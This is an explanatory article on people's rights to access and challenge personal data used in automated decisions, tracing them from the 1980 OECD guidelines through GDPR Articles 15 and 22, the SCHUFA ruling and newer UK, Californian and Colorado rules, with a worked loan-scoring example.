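# Access and challenge rights over personal data, and the control they give people over automated decisions

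## The four rights and the parts of an automated decision

Access and challenge rights let people find out what information an organisation holds about them, see it, and have mistakes corrected. They are part of data protection law, which governs how companies and public bodies handle information about individuals. At first the rights covered records, such as a credit file or a medical history. Lawmakers, most of them European, later added rights over decisions that software makes using those records, such as refusing a loan.

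The best-known statement of the older rights is the *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted on 23 September 1980. The guidelines set out eight principles for handling personal data. OECD members worried that computers made it easy to store wrong or intrusive records about people. They also worried that the laws countries were passing in response differed enough to threaten the flow of data across borders, on which banks and insurers depended. The guidelines are a non-binding recommendation that set a minimum countries could write into their own law.

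The guidelines apply to personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable individual. That individual is the data subject. The controller is the organisation that decides on the contents and use of the data, even if another company does the storing and computing on its behalf. Paragraph 13, the individual participation principle, gives people the right:

- (a) to find out, from the controller or by some other route, whether the controller has data about them;
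- (b) to receive those data within a reasonable time, in a reasonable manner, in a form they can readily understand, and either free or at a charge that is not excessive;
- (c) to get reasons if the controller refuses either request, and to challenge the refusal;
- (d) to challenge the data themselves and, if the challenge succeeds, to have them "erased, rectified, completed or amended".

The drafters, a group of government experts under the Australian judge Michael Kirby, explained in a memorandum how they meant this to work. Access should be simple, with controllers handling requests as part of their daily business and without legal proceedings. The time for responding normally runs from when the request arrives. The data need not come directly from the controller. For example, a doctor might pass on medical data, and in some countries a public inspection authority acts as an intermediary.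 Each country decides whether people can get a copy of their data or only inspect it. A challenge can begin with a complaint to the controller and end in court, but the person who brings it does not choose the remedy. Domestic law might require a correction, or only a note on the file that the data are in dispute.

Anyone who challenges a record also needs a standard to judge it by, and the drafters pointed to the other principles for one. The most useful is the data quality principle, under which personal data should be relevant to their purpose and, as far as that purpose requires, accurate, complete and up to date.

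The memorandum endorses the general view that access and challenge are "perhaps the most important privacy protection safeguard", though it accepts that the rights cannot be absolute. It briefly gives two reasons. National laws of the 1970s gave people access so that they could check whether the data about them were accurate and appropriate. Those laws also had the broader aim of "individual awareness, participation and control" at every stage from collection to erasure. The memorandum treats the openness principle in paragraph 12 as a prerequisite for the rights in paragraph 13, because people cannot request a file they have never heard of. Under that principle, people should be able to learn that data exist, what they are for and who controls them.

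### Where the rights came from

Much of this had been proposed before 1980. In the early 1970s the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) set up a committee on automated record-keeping, which Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation later chaired. In its 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, the committee concluded that record-keeping systems could now affect people far more easily than people could affect the systems. It proposed a federal code with five basic principles. Two of them, which closely resemble paragraph 13, required that people have a way to learn what a record about them contains and a way to correct it. An organisation that disagreed with a correction would have to note the person's claim and include the claim whenever it passed on the disputed data.

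The committee also proposed that data be accurate enough to ensure fairness in any "determination" about a person's rights, opportunities or benefits. People would have a right to contest the data, but not the determination.

France went further after a press report revealed SAFARI, a government project to link everything the state held on its citizens through a single identifier. The scandal led to a data law (Djeffal, 2020, *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*). Parliament adopted the final text in December 1977, and it became law in 1978. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) gives people the right to see their data in plain language and have errors corrected, and usually puts the burden of proof on the record-keeper in a dispute.

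Under Article 2 of the French law, no court may base a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality, and no public office or private company may base one on such a profile alone. Under Article 3, people may know and contest both the information and the reasoning used in automated processing when an organisation relies on the results against them. The danger these articles address was mostly still in the future when the law was written. According to Djeffal, French legislators had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

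When the OECD's experts met, one member country already had a right that covered the reasoning behind a decision. The experts considered a similar right to reasons for any adverse decision based on personal data. According to the memorandum, the idea "met with sympathy", but the group thought it too broad for a privacy framework. The experts added that such a right might still be appropriate, for instance to alert people to their other rights. The right to reasons in paragraph 13 therefore covers only a refusal to hand over data. Under it, a bank must explain why it refused a customer's request for their file, but not why it refused them a loan.

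The omission has lasted. In its revision of the guidelines, the OECD (2013) changed little in paragraph 13 except the pronouns, because its expert group found the eight principles "generally sound". In the next review, the OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the Recommendation of the Council* (2021), nearly all of the 31 countries that answered the questionnaire named keeping up with technology as one of their main regulatory challenges. They ranked artificial intelligence as the main challenge to privacy, but still preferred further guidance to new wording. National laws elsewhere have followed the 1980 pattern. The Australian Law Reform Commission, for example, describes Australia's access and correction rules as a general reflection of the individual participation principle.

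The European Union spread the French idea to other countries. Early German data protection laws and Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, had no rule on automated decisions. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive did, and every member state had to adopt a version of that rule. Article 12 of the directive, which Better Regulation reproduces, contains the rights to confirmation, to the data in intelligible form and to rectification, which means correcting inaccurate data or completing incomplete data. It adds a right to "knowledge of the logic involved" in automated processing, at least for the decisions that Article 15 restricts. During the negotiations, the European Parliament had proposed more, including a right to challenge the "information and arguments" behind an unfavourable result, which is close to the wording of the French Article 3.

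Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, pointed out that Article 15 was unusual because it governed a type of decision, while almost every other rule in data protection law governs the processing of data. The European Commission had justified the article with the worry that powerful institutions would make decisions based solely on a person's "data shadow", leaving the person no way to influence the result. Bygrave thought the difference between regulating data and regulating decisions mattered little in practice, since every decision involves processing data. That is fair as a point about which activities the law covers, but the difference can decide the case for someone whose rights cover only the data, as the example below shows.

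The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive and has applied since May 2018. Public bodies called supervisory authorities enforce it and hear complaints. Under its Article 15, people can make an access request to find out whether a controller uses data about them and to receive those data with information on their use. Where software makes a decision about them, the controller must also supply "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the regulation puts it in the copy in Algolia's *Rights of the data subject*. Article 22, which replaced the directive's Article 15, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects.

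The regulation may soon change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook*, a press release of 21 October 2026, announced the member states' common position on simplifying it. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the governments would keep the regulation's definition of personal data and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. That definition determines which data people have the right to see and correct.

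### Inside a lending decision

An automated decision is a decision that software makes about a person. It usually has several parts. Suppose a lender uses software to decide on loan applications. The input data are what applicants enter in a form and what the lender already has on file, such as their payment history. From these data the software works out features, the measured properties of a person that a model takes as input. This lender's model has three features: income in thousands, number of missed payments, and years at the current address. Features often differ from the raw data. For example, a file may contain sixty dated payment entries, but the model receives only a count of the missed ones.

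The model itself is a formula:

z = −1.0 + 0.04 × income − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address

The numbers in it are weights, which the lender obtained by training: it ran a fitting procedure on past loans to find the weights that best matched who had repaid and who had not. The weights determine how much each feature counts. For example, one missed payment cancels out 20 thousand of income (0.8 ÷ 0.04 = 20).

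Since z can be any number, the software converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. When z is 0 the score is 0.5, and it rises as z rises. Finally, the threshold is the cut-off that turns the score into a yes or a no. The lender approves applications that score at least 0.5 and refuses the rest. The approval or refusal is the outcome.

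Now take an applicant with an income of 30 thousand who has lived at her address for one year. Her file shows one missed payment. The entry is an error, because she paid on time. The calculation runs:

z = −1.0 + 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.5

score = 1 / (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.38

The score is below 0.5, so the lender refuses her. The false entry lowered z by 0.8, and z was 0.5 below the cutoff, so she would have got the loan without that entry.

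The lender treats the 0.38 as an estimate of how likely she is to repay. The score is an inference because the lender derived it rather than collecting it from her or anyone else. Inferences can also be inputs to the formula. A lender without a payslip might guess an applicant's income from her spending and use the guess as a feature.

Bygrave distinguishes generating a profile, in which an organisation looks for patterns in data, from applying it to a particular person. The lender generates a profile when it trains its model and applies it when it scores the applicant. It uses her own data only at that second stage. If she has never borrowed from this lender before, the weights that count against her come entirely from other people's loans.

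### Which right reaches which part

The table sets the parts of the lender's decision against paragraph 13 and against what the GDPR adds.

| Part | In the example | Under OECD paragraph 13 | Added by the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Payment history with one false entry | Confirmation, access, challenge | Information on how the controller uses the data |
| Features | Income 30, missed payments 1, years at address 1 | Confirmation, access, challenge | The same |
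| Trained model | The four weights | Nothing | Information about the logic involved |
| Score, an inference | 0.38 | Access and challenge, if the score counts as personal data | Information about the logic involved |
| Threshold | 0.5 | Nothing | Information about the logic involved |
| Outcome | Refusal | Access to the record of it; no reasons, no challenge | Limits on decisions that software makes alone, with a right to contest them |

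The entries in the last column hold only for some decisions, and how much detail counts as "meaningful" is disputed. The paragraph 13 column is more settled, apart from the score. A score attached to the applicant's name should qualify as personal data under the 1980 definition, which covers "any information" about an identifiable person. The drafters also had judgements about people in mind, since they warned in the memorandum that opinions and evaluative data can mislead when used for an unrelated purpose. Experts whom the OECD consulted for its 2021 review noted that personal data increasingly include data that organisations derive or infer. Even if the applicant can see her score, she would find it harder to prove wrong than a payment record, because she can show a receipt for the payment she made but has no comparable document to show that her chance of repaying was better than 0.38.

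The weights and the threshold are easier to classify because they would be the same for any applicant, so they are facts about the lender's policy and not about her. The table leaves out the right to reasons because it doesn't apply to any part of the loan decision. It applies if the lender refuses to show her the file.

Paragraph 13 does not contain the word "decision", and this omission disadvantages the applicant even though the facts are on her side. She can ask whether the lender has data about her, receive the payment history, point out the false entry and have it corrected. But the paragraph's only remedies are erasure, rectification, completion and amendment. None of them obliges the lender to run the formula again, so she may have to reapply.

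Her position would be weaker still if the missed payment were real and she accepted every entry in the file, but objected that one late payment should not outweigh 20 thousand of income. That is a complaint about a weight, which paragraph 13 does not cover. In its 2021 review, the OECD suggested a more generous reading, in which the right to challenge data already goes part of the way towards dealing with bias and other harm from AI systems. That may be true where the harm comes from a wrong entry in somebody's file, but correcting one applicant's record leaves the weights unchanged for her and for everyone who applies after her.

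## Confirmation and access: how a request works and what comes back

The refused applicant in the lender example cannot have the false payment entry corrected until she knows about it, and the refusal letter may well not mention it. She can find out by making an access request under Article 15 of the GDPR, which the lender must answer even if it has no data about her. Article 12 sets the rules for when and in what form the lender must reply.

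Both articles are short, so much of the practical detail comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's supervisory authorities agree on how to interpret the regulation. Its *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023) do not bind courts, but authorities rely on them when deciding complaints.

### Making the request

There is no official form. The applicant only needs to write that she wants to know what data the lender has about her, and she doesn't have to mention the GDPR. She can use any contact address the lender gives its customers, even if the lender prefers another, and a message to her regular account manager counts too. The EDPB makes an exception for addresses that plainly serve another purpose, such as one a gym posts in its changing room for complaints about cleaning.

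The applicant doesn't have to explain why she wants the data either. In the EDPB's example, an employer must answer a dismissed employee who requests their file to prepare a lawsuit, unless national law limits what the parties to a lawsuit can get from each other. In October 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that controllers cannot refuse a request because the person has a purpose other than checking that the processing is lawful. The applicant can therefore use an access request to gather evidence for a dispute about her loan.

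Her request covers everything unless she narrows it. A lender with a large amount of data about her may ask which part she wants, but it must also tell her which of its activities could involve her data so that she can choose. If she replies that she wants all of it, the lender must provide it.

The lender must respond as soon as possible, and within one month of receiving the request. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must tell her why. The first copy is free, even if it is expensive to produce.

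### Checking who is asking

Before the lender sends anything, it has to find the applicant's records and confirm that she is the person asking. It may ask for more information only if it has reasonable doubts about her identity, and only as much as it needs to resolve them. The amount depends on the kind of data and the harm that could result if the wrong person received it.

If the applicant has an online account, logging in should normally be enough to confirm her identity. If she calls, the lender could send a one-time code to the phone number it has on file. The EDPB considers a copy of an identity card generally inappropriate because the copy is itself a security risk, though it accepts that one may be justified for sensitive data such as medical records. Even then, people can usually black out details such as their photo and nationality, and the controller should not keep the copy after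 checking it. In an EDPB example close to the applicant's situation, a bank customer asks for the data he needs for an assessment of his creditworthiness, and the bank first wants notarised proof of his identity. The EDPB thinks this goes too far unless national law requires it.

Too little checking is also dangerous. In *GDPArrrrr* (2019), James Pavur and Casey Knerr describe sending access requests to about 150 companies in the name of Pavur's fiancée, with her consent. Pavur posed as her, starting with little more than her name and contact details. About a quarter of the companies that held data about her handed it over without properly verifying the request, and the data included her US social security number. The experiment involved only one victim, so the exact share may not carry over to other people, but it shows that an access request can be an easy way to steal someone's identity.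 The methods the EDPB recommends would have stopped much of this, because an impostor can't usually log in to the victim's account or read a code sent to her phone.

### Finding and copying the data

The lender has to search all its computer systems and any organised paper files, as well as data that other companies process on its behalf. It should search by whatever its systems use to sort records, such as a name, a customer number or an IP address. The EDPB sees no general exemption for searches that take a lot of effort.

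The reply should reflect the lender's records as they were when the request arrived, including any entries that are wrong. If the lender quietly removed the false entry before replying, the applicant would receive a file without the error and still not know why she had been refused. The lender also has to make sure its routine deletions don't erase her data while it works on the request.

The applicant is entitled to a copy that she can keep, but controllers and data subjects disagreed over what a "copy" is. In *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), a man asked CRIF, a credit reporting agency, for copies of the emails and database extracts that contained his data, but CRIF sent him a summary list instead. According to the EU Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-487/21* (2023), a copy must be a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of all the data. Controllers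 must also supply extracts from documents or databases, or even entire documents, where people need them to exercise their rights effectively.

A reply containing only "missed payments: 1" would fail this test. The sixty dated entries behind that count are also the applicant's data, and without them she couldn't tell which payment the lender thinks she missed. If the entry came from a credit agency's report, she would have a good argument for seeing that part of the report too, since the context might show how the mistake happened.

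The person who receives the data must also be able to understand them. If the lender's system records a missed payment as "status 2", the lender must explain the code. The EDPB discusses a social media company that answers a request with hundreds of pages of activity logs. Even if this formally provides the data, the user can learn little from them. The company could instead present the data in layers, starting with an overview, as long as the user can get all the layers at once.

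### Information about how the lender uses the data

Along with the data, the lender must say what it does with them. Much of this already appears in general terms in its privacy notice, but the reply has to be specific to the applicant.

The lender must state which data it uses for which purpose. For example, if it used her payment history to score her application and will use it again to train the next version of its model, it should tell her about both uses.

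It must also give any available information about where it got data that she did not supply herself. The EDPB gives the example of a shop whose privacy notice names three credit agencies it might consult. A customer who makes an access request should learn which of them the shop used. This could be the most useful part of the reply for the loan applicant. If an agency supplied the false entry, other lenders may be receiving it too, so she needs to get it corrected at the agency.

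The EU Court's *Österreichische Post* ruling of January 2023 strengthened the right to know who has received the data. Austria's postal company had told a man only what kinds of customers it passed data to. The Court held that people can ask for the actual recipients, and that the controller must then name them unless it cannot identify them or can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. If the lender shared the applicant's score with an insurer, it should therefore name the insurer if asked.

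In its reply, the lender must also state how long it will keep the data. The EDPB does not accept a phrase like "deletion after expiry of the statutory storage periods", because the applicant couldn't work out a date from it. The lender must tell her which rights she has over the data, such as rectification, and that she can complain to a supervisory authority.

### Confirming that software made the decision

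Article 15 also entitles people to know whether the controller makes automated decisions about them. A refusal letter can look the same whether an employee or a program made the decision, so an applicant may assume that a person considered her case and not realise that she could ask for a human review or contest the decision under Article 22. If software did decide, she is also entitled to information about the logic involved. The EU Court ruled on that entitlement in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a case about automated credit scoring.

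The confirmation has a weakness, because the duty to give it is tied to the decisions that Article 22 covers. If an employee signs off on whatever the software recommends, the lender might reply that it makes no automated decisions, and the applicant would find this hard to check. But her score is in the lender's records whoever took the final decision, so if the copy of her data includes a score of 0.38, she knows that software at least played a part.

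### What counts as the applicant's data

That clue is only available if the score counts as her personal data. The GDPR's definition is as wide as the OECD's, and the EDPB reads it broadly. In its view, access covers four kinds of data that a model might use or produce:

- data the person supplied, such as the income on the application form;
- data the controller observed, such as transactions and visits to its website;
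- data it derived from other data, such as the number of missed payments;
- data it inferred, such as a credit score or a guess at someone's income.

The EU Court read the right of access more narrowly in *YS* (2014). Applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal document in which an official had assessed their case. The Court held that the facts about them in the document, such as their nationality and religion, were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that applicants could not check the analysis for accuracy and have it corrected, as they could with a fact, and that access to it would serve openness in public administration rather than data protection.

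In *Nowak* (2017), the Court took a broader view of personal data. A candidate had failed a professional exam and asked to see his script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data, because opinions and assessments count if they relate to the person. The exam questions were not his personal data.

A credit score is closer to the examiner's comments than to the legal analysis in *YS*, because it assesses one person and affects what happens to her. The model's weights are more like the exam questions, since the lender applies the same ones to everybody. *YS* could still help a controller that wants to withhold a written account of how it applied its lending rules to a customer, and the Court's point about accuracy raises a fair question about scores, which are hard to prove wrong. But the EDPB knew of both rulings when it listed credit scores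 among the data that controllers must provide.

The same broad reading covers what employees write down. In an example from the EDPB's guidelines, a job applicant is entitled to the interviewer's notes, including subjective comments about the applicant's behaviour, unless national law provides an exemption. Data can also relate to someone who played no part in creating them. If a thief uses a stolen identity to gamble online, the victim can ask the casino for the records of the games. The same reasoning would apply to the records of a loan that a fraudster took out in the victim's name.

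### What the lender should send her

Suppose that the applicant asks for everything and that the lender's software made the decision alone. The reply should contain:

- confirmation that the lender uses data about her;
- the details from her application form;
- her full payment history, including the false entry;
- the three features: income 30, missed payments 1, years at address 1;
- her score of 0.38, the recorded refusal and any other inferences, such as an estimate of her income from her spending;
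- her correspondence with the lender, along with notes about her and any recorded calls;
- the purposes for which the lender uses each kind of data;
- the source of any data she did not supply, such as the name of a credit agency;
- the names of those who received her data;
- how long the lender will keep each kind of data;
- her rights over the data, including the right to complain;
- confirmation that software made the decision, with information about the logic involved and the consequences for her.

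She can use this reply to find the error by comparing the payment history with her bank statements. She would not receive the data about past borrowers that the lender used to train its model, because those data are about other people.

### How controllers answer in practice

Many replies fall short of this. In 2024, 30 supervisory authorities jointly checked how controllers handle access requests, mostly by sending them a questionnaire. The EDPB published the results in its *2024 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2025). The authorities contacted 13,893 controllers and 1,185 responded, split about evenly between public bodies and private companies. Most of those that didn't respond were in the few countries where the authority had written to thousands of organisations. Where authorities used the questionnaire in a formal investigation, every controller answered.

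About 74% of respondents said they had received ten access requests or fewer in 2023. Some of these were large organisations, and some had been the subject of complaints to the authority. The EDPB thinks the true numbers were probably higher, because some controllers do not recognise a request that fails to mention the GDPR, and many have no central record of the requests they receive. The EDPB also suggests that people may not know about the right, or may use it only when they are already in a dispute.

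Twelve authorities rated the controllers' compliance as high or very high, and seven rated it as average. Ten said that the answers varied too much, or were too few, for an overall rating. The authorities still found many ways in which replies were incomplete:

- Some controllers searched only their most commonly used databases, or sent every requester the same predefined set of data.
- Some left out whole categories, such as emails with the person, internal messages or data in backups.
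- Some answered a repeat request by listing only what had changed since the previous one.
- Some never supplied extracts from documents, despite the EU Court's ruling in the CRIF case.
- Many named only categories of recipients unless the person specifically asked for names.
- Some just referred people to their privacy policy.

One controller excluded pseudonymised data, which are stored under a code instead of a name but still count as personal data. White reports that the EU governments' negotiating position on the GDPR would add standards for pseudonymisation.

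A few authorities also found controllers wrongly demanding extra proof of identity from everyone who made a request. Some controllers also keep their replies for a very long time, even though a full reply gathers in one place much of what an organisation knows about someone. Retention periods ranged from six months to 20 years in the Netherlands, and from three to 45 years in Czechia.

The compliance ratings are somewhat uncertain because they rest largely on what controllers reported about themselves. Where responding was voluntary, the controllers that answered may have been more confident in their procedures than those that did not, and the EDPB lists fear of an investigation as a possible reason for not answering. The faults that controllers reported are more credible, since they had little reason to invent them for their own regulator. The EDPB does not mention scores or other inferences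 among the omissions it describes, but the questionnaire may not have revealed them.

A more direct test is to send requests and see what comes back. For *How do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (2020), Jacob Leon Kröger, Jens Lindemann and Dominik Herrmann sent requests to the vendors of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, 19% to 26% of the vendors were unreachable or did not reply, and only 15% to 53% fulfilled the request. The share that fulfilled it fell between the start of the GDPR in May 2018 and the final round, contrary to what the researchers expected. Between 7% and 13% of replies contained misleading statements.

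These results are several years old and come from app vendors, so a lender probably handles requests better than they suggest. In the joint check, larger organisations and those that received many requests tended to have better procedures, and a few authorities saw higher compliance in regulated sectors such as banking. Even so, the applicant should check the reply against the list above and write back if her payment history or score is missing. The EDPB treats a follow-up about an incomplete answer as a reminder of the first request, so the lender can't dismiss it as a repeat or charge her for it.

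## Which decisions the rights cover

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The lender's duty to confirm that software refused the applicant depends on this article, as does her right to have a person reconsider her application.

### The three conditions

The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) divides the article's rule into three conditions. There must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

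The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions with legal or similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without any human involvement. Most other examples come from guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Legal effects include a cancelled contract or a refused housing benefit. Decisions about credit, jobs, health care and education usually count as similarly significant. Most targeted advertising does not, but the Working Party thought it could if, for example, a company kept showing advertisements for high-interest loans to people it knew to be in financial difficulty. A high price can also count if it effectively keeps someone from getting a product or service.

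The word "solely" is harder to apply, because some employees sign off on whatever the software recommends. In the authorities' view, the article still covers a decision when human involvement is only a token. Human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers all the relevant data.

What counts as a "decision" can be unclear when companies divide the work. One company calculates a score and another uses it to say yes or no, and each can claim that the other decided. The EU Court of Justice addressed this problem in the SCHUFA case.

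### When a controller may still let software decide

Article 22 allows decisions of this kind in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards.

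The lender in the example would rely on the contract exception, which also covers the steps before a contract exists. It would have to show that the automated decision was necessary. The authorities read that word narrowly, so the decision doesn't qualify if the lender could use another effective method that intrudes less on people's privacy. The authorities' guidelines give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and can't practically sort them without software. A bank with a similar volume of loan applications could make the same argument, but a small lender with forty applications a week would find it much harder.

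Consent is a difficult alternative because it must be freely given, and an applicant who can get a loan only by agreeing to an automated decision has little choice.

The rule is stricter for special categories of data, which include information about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Even when an automated decision is necessary for a contract, a controller may base it on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases.

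A lender can break this rule without meaning to. Bank transactions show payments to clinics, churches and political parties, and in 2022 the EU Court held that data which indirectly reveal sensitive facts are also sensitive data. If the lender's model used spending patterns as features, some of its refusals might rest on health data even though its database has no health field.

### A ban, or a right that people must invoke

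For years lawyers disagreed about what a "right not to be subject" to a decision means. Some read it as a ban, so that controllers may not take such decisions unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains. Others thought controllers may take them until the person objects, much as companies may send direct marketing until someone tells them to stop.

The wording supports the second reading. Article 22 is phrased as a right, and it appears in the regulation's chapter on the rights of the data subject, directly after the right to object. But this reading fits badly with the exceptions. If controllers could automate freely until somebody objected, a lender that had obtained an applicant's explicit consent would owe her human intervention and a way to contest the result, while a lender that had not sought her consent would owe her neither until she objected. It is hard to see why lawmakers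 would have wanted that.

It matters whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a ban or a right that people must invoke, because loan applicants who can't tell from a refusal letter that software made the decision would not know to object. If it is a ban, a supervisory authority can act against the lender without waiting for a customer to complain.

The authorities' guidelines treated the article as a ban. In December 2023 the EU Court also read it as a prohibition in principle, which individuals do not have to invoke, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

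### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates scores estimating how likely people are to meet their payment commitments, and sells them to banks and other companies. A woman the Court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA had passed negative information about her to the lender. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong.

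SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculates scores in general. It would not tell her which data it had used for hers or how it had weighted them, because it regarded its method as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The supervisory authority of the German state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ took the authority to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU Court whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

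In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The dispute was over whether a score could count as a decision. The other two conditions were not contested, since software at SCHUFA, the German credit agency, produced the scores and a refused loan plainly affects the applicant.

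The Court read "decision" broadly, partly because a narrow reading would have left people like OQ without protection. If only the lender made a decision, only the lender would have to explain the logic involved to OQ, and it usually doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

After the ruling, a credit agency whose score counts as an automated decision needs one of the three exceptions, and it normally has no contract with the people it scores. The contract exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", so an agency might argue that the lender's contract is enough. The Court did not settle this. It left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether a German provision on scoring could serve as the authorising law, and it had serious doubts that the provision was compatible with EU law.

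### When a person weighs the score

Verfassungsblog is less certain than the Court that a SCHUFA score is a decision. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's account that an insufficient score almost always leads to a refusal. The outcome therefore depended on how German lenders behaved, and other lenders may use scores differently.

Suppose that the applicant's lender buys her score of 0.38 from an agency instead of calculating it, and consider three ways of using it.

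In the first case, the lender's software refuses everyone who scores below 0.5. The refusal is an automated decision, and so is the score, because the lender draws strongly on it.

In the second example, an employee signs each refusal but departs from the score only about once in a hundred cases. The agency's score still counts as a decision. The lender's refusal probably does too, because the employee has little real influence.

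In the third case, an employee reads the score together with the applicant's payslip and employment history, phones her, and then refuses the loan. This employee approves 95 of every 100 people who score above 0.5 and 33 of every 100 who score below it. The employee's involvement is real, so the refusal is not solely automated. The score may not be a decision either, because the employee overrules a third of low scores. Yet if the people on either side of the cutoff are otherwise alike, a low score reduces someone's chance of a loan by 62 percentage points. The applicant could easily lose the loan because of a wrong score and have no rights under Article 22.

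The Court did not say how much influence is "strong", so the third case might still fall under its test, but the applicant would find this hard to prove. The figures of 95 and 33 describe the lender's other customers, so an access request would not produce them. A supervisory authority could demand them, and the agency might not know them. The same score can be a decision when one lender uses it but not when another does, so an agency may not be able to tell which of its scores fall under Article 22.

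The gap exists only where a human weighs the score. If the lender's software combined the agency's score with nineteen other features and refused the applicant, the lender's decision would be solely automated, even if the score contributed very little. She would then have her rights against the lender, though perhaps not against the agency.

Even in the third case, she keeps her rights over the data, including the score. But she can't count on an explanation of the logic involved, a review by another person, or a way to contest the refusal.

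### Where other laws draw the line

Lawmakers elsewhere have chosen different triggers. Some leave the gap open, and one law largely closes it.

| Law | What sets off the duty | What the person gets | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A ban with three exceptions; under the contract and consent exceptions, human intervention, a chance to comment and a right to contest | Applies since May 2018 |
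| UK: Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR | A decision with such effects and no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to comment, human intervention and a right to contest; a ban with exceptions only for sensitive data | In force since February 2026 |
| California: rules on automated decision-making technology | Technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions on lending, housing, education, work or health care | Notice beforehand, a right to opt out (with exceptions), and an explanation on request | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
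| Colorado: 2026 law on automated decisions | Technology materially influences a decision on matters such as credit, jobs, housing or insurance | Notice; after an adverse decision, an explanation, correction of wrong data and human review where commercially reasonable | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| Council of Europe: modernised Convention 108, Article 9 | Software alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone | A right to have their views considered, and to learn the reasoning behind the processing | Takes effect only after enough states ratify it |

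The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A British lender no longer needs a contract, an authorising law or explicit consent to let software decide about loans, as long as it provides the safeguards. The old ban, with its exceptions, now applies only to decisions that use special categories of data. The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and controllers must consider how far a decision relies on profiling when judging whether human involvement was meaningful. That could help someone whose loan officer relied heavily on a score. But ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, and British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA judgment.

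An early draft of the California privacy regulator's rules also covered tools that substantially helped a human to decide, but the final rules cover only tools that replace the human or come close to it. A company falls outside the rules if the person deciding knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The employee in the third case above meets these conditions, so the rules would not help the applicant.

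A loan applicant might get little from California's rules on automated decisions, even if software alone made the decision, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that lenders handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. That exemption covers much of a loan file. The rules are likely to matter more to job applicants and employees. The most unusual feature of the rules is the opt-out, which lets people refuse an automated decision in advance. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

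Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law dropped the original act's general duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but its test for which decisions are covered is still the broadest of the five. The software's output only has to materially influence the decision, even if a human makes it. The law would cover all three of the lender's arrangements, including the one in which the employee weighs the score with other evidence. But the company has to provide a human review only as far as that is commercially reasonable.

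The 2018 protocol modernising the Council of Europe's Convention 108 added a rule on automated decisions. The rule is weaker than the GDPR's, since it gives people only a right not to be subject to such a decision "without having [their] views taken into consideration", and a national law with suitable safeguards can remove even that. The protocol's right to know the reasoning behind the processing covers more decisions, because it applies whenever an organisation uses the results on someone, even if software did not decide alone. The applicant in the loan officer's case would therefore have a right to the reasoning, which Article 22 does not give. The protocol needs 38 ratifications to take effect and did not yet have them in 2025.

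### The EU's plan to change Article 22

The EU may move part of the way towards the British approach. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. The Commission presents it as a simplification and estimates that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 (Turki 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). The bill would also give controllers more grounds to refuse access requests.

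The Commission wanted to replace the "right not to be subject" in Article 22 with a rule setting out when controllers may take automated decisions. It also wanted to loosen the contract exception, so that an automated decision could be necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken" by other means. A lender could then have qualified for the exception even if its staff could have handled the applications just as well.

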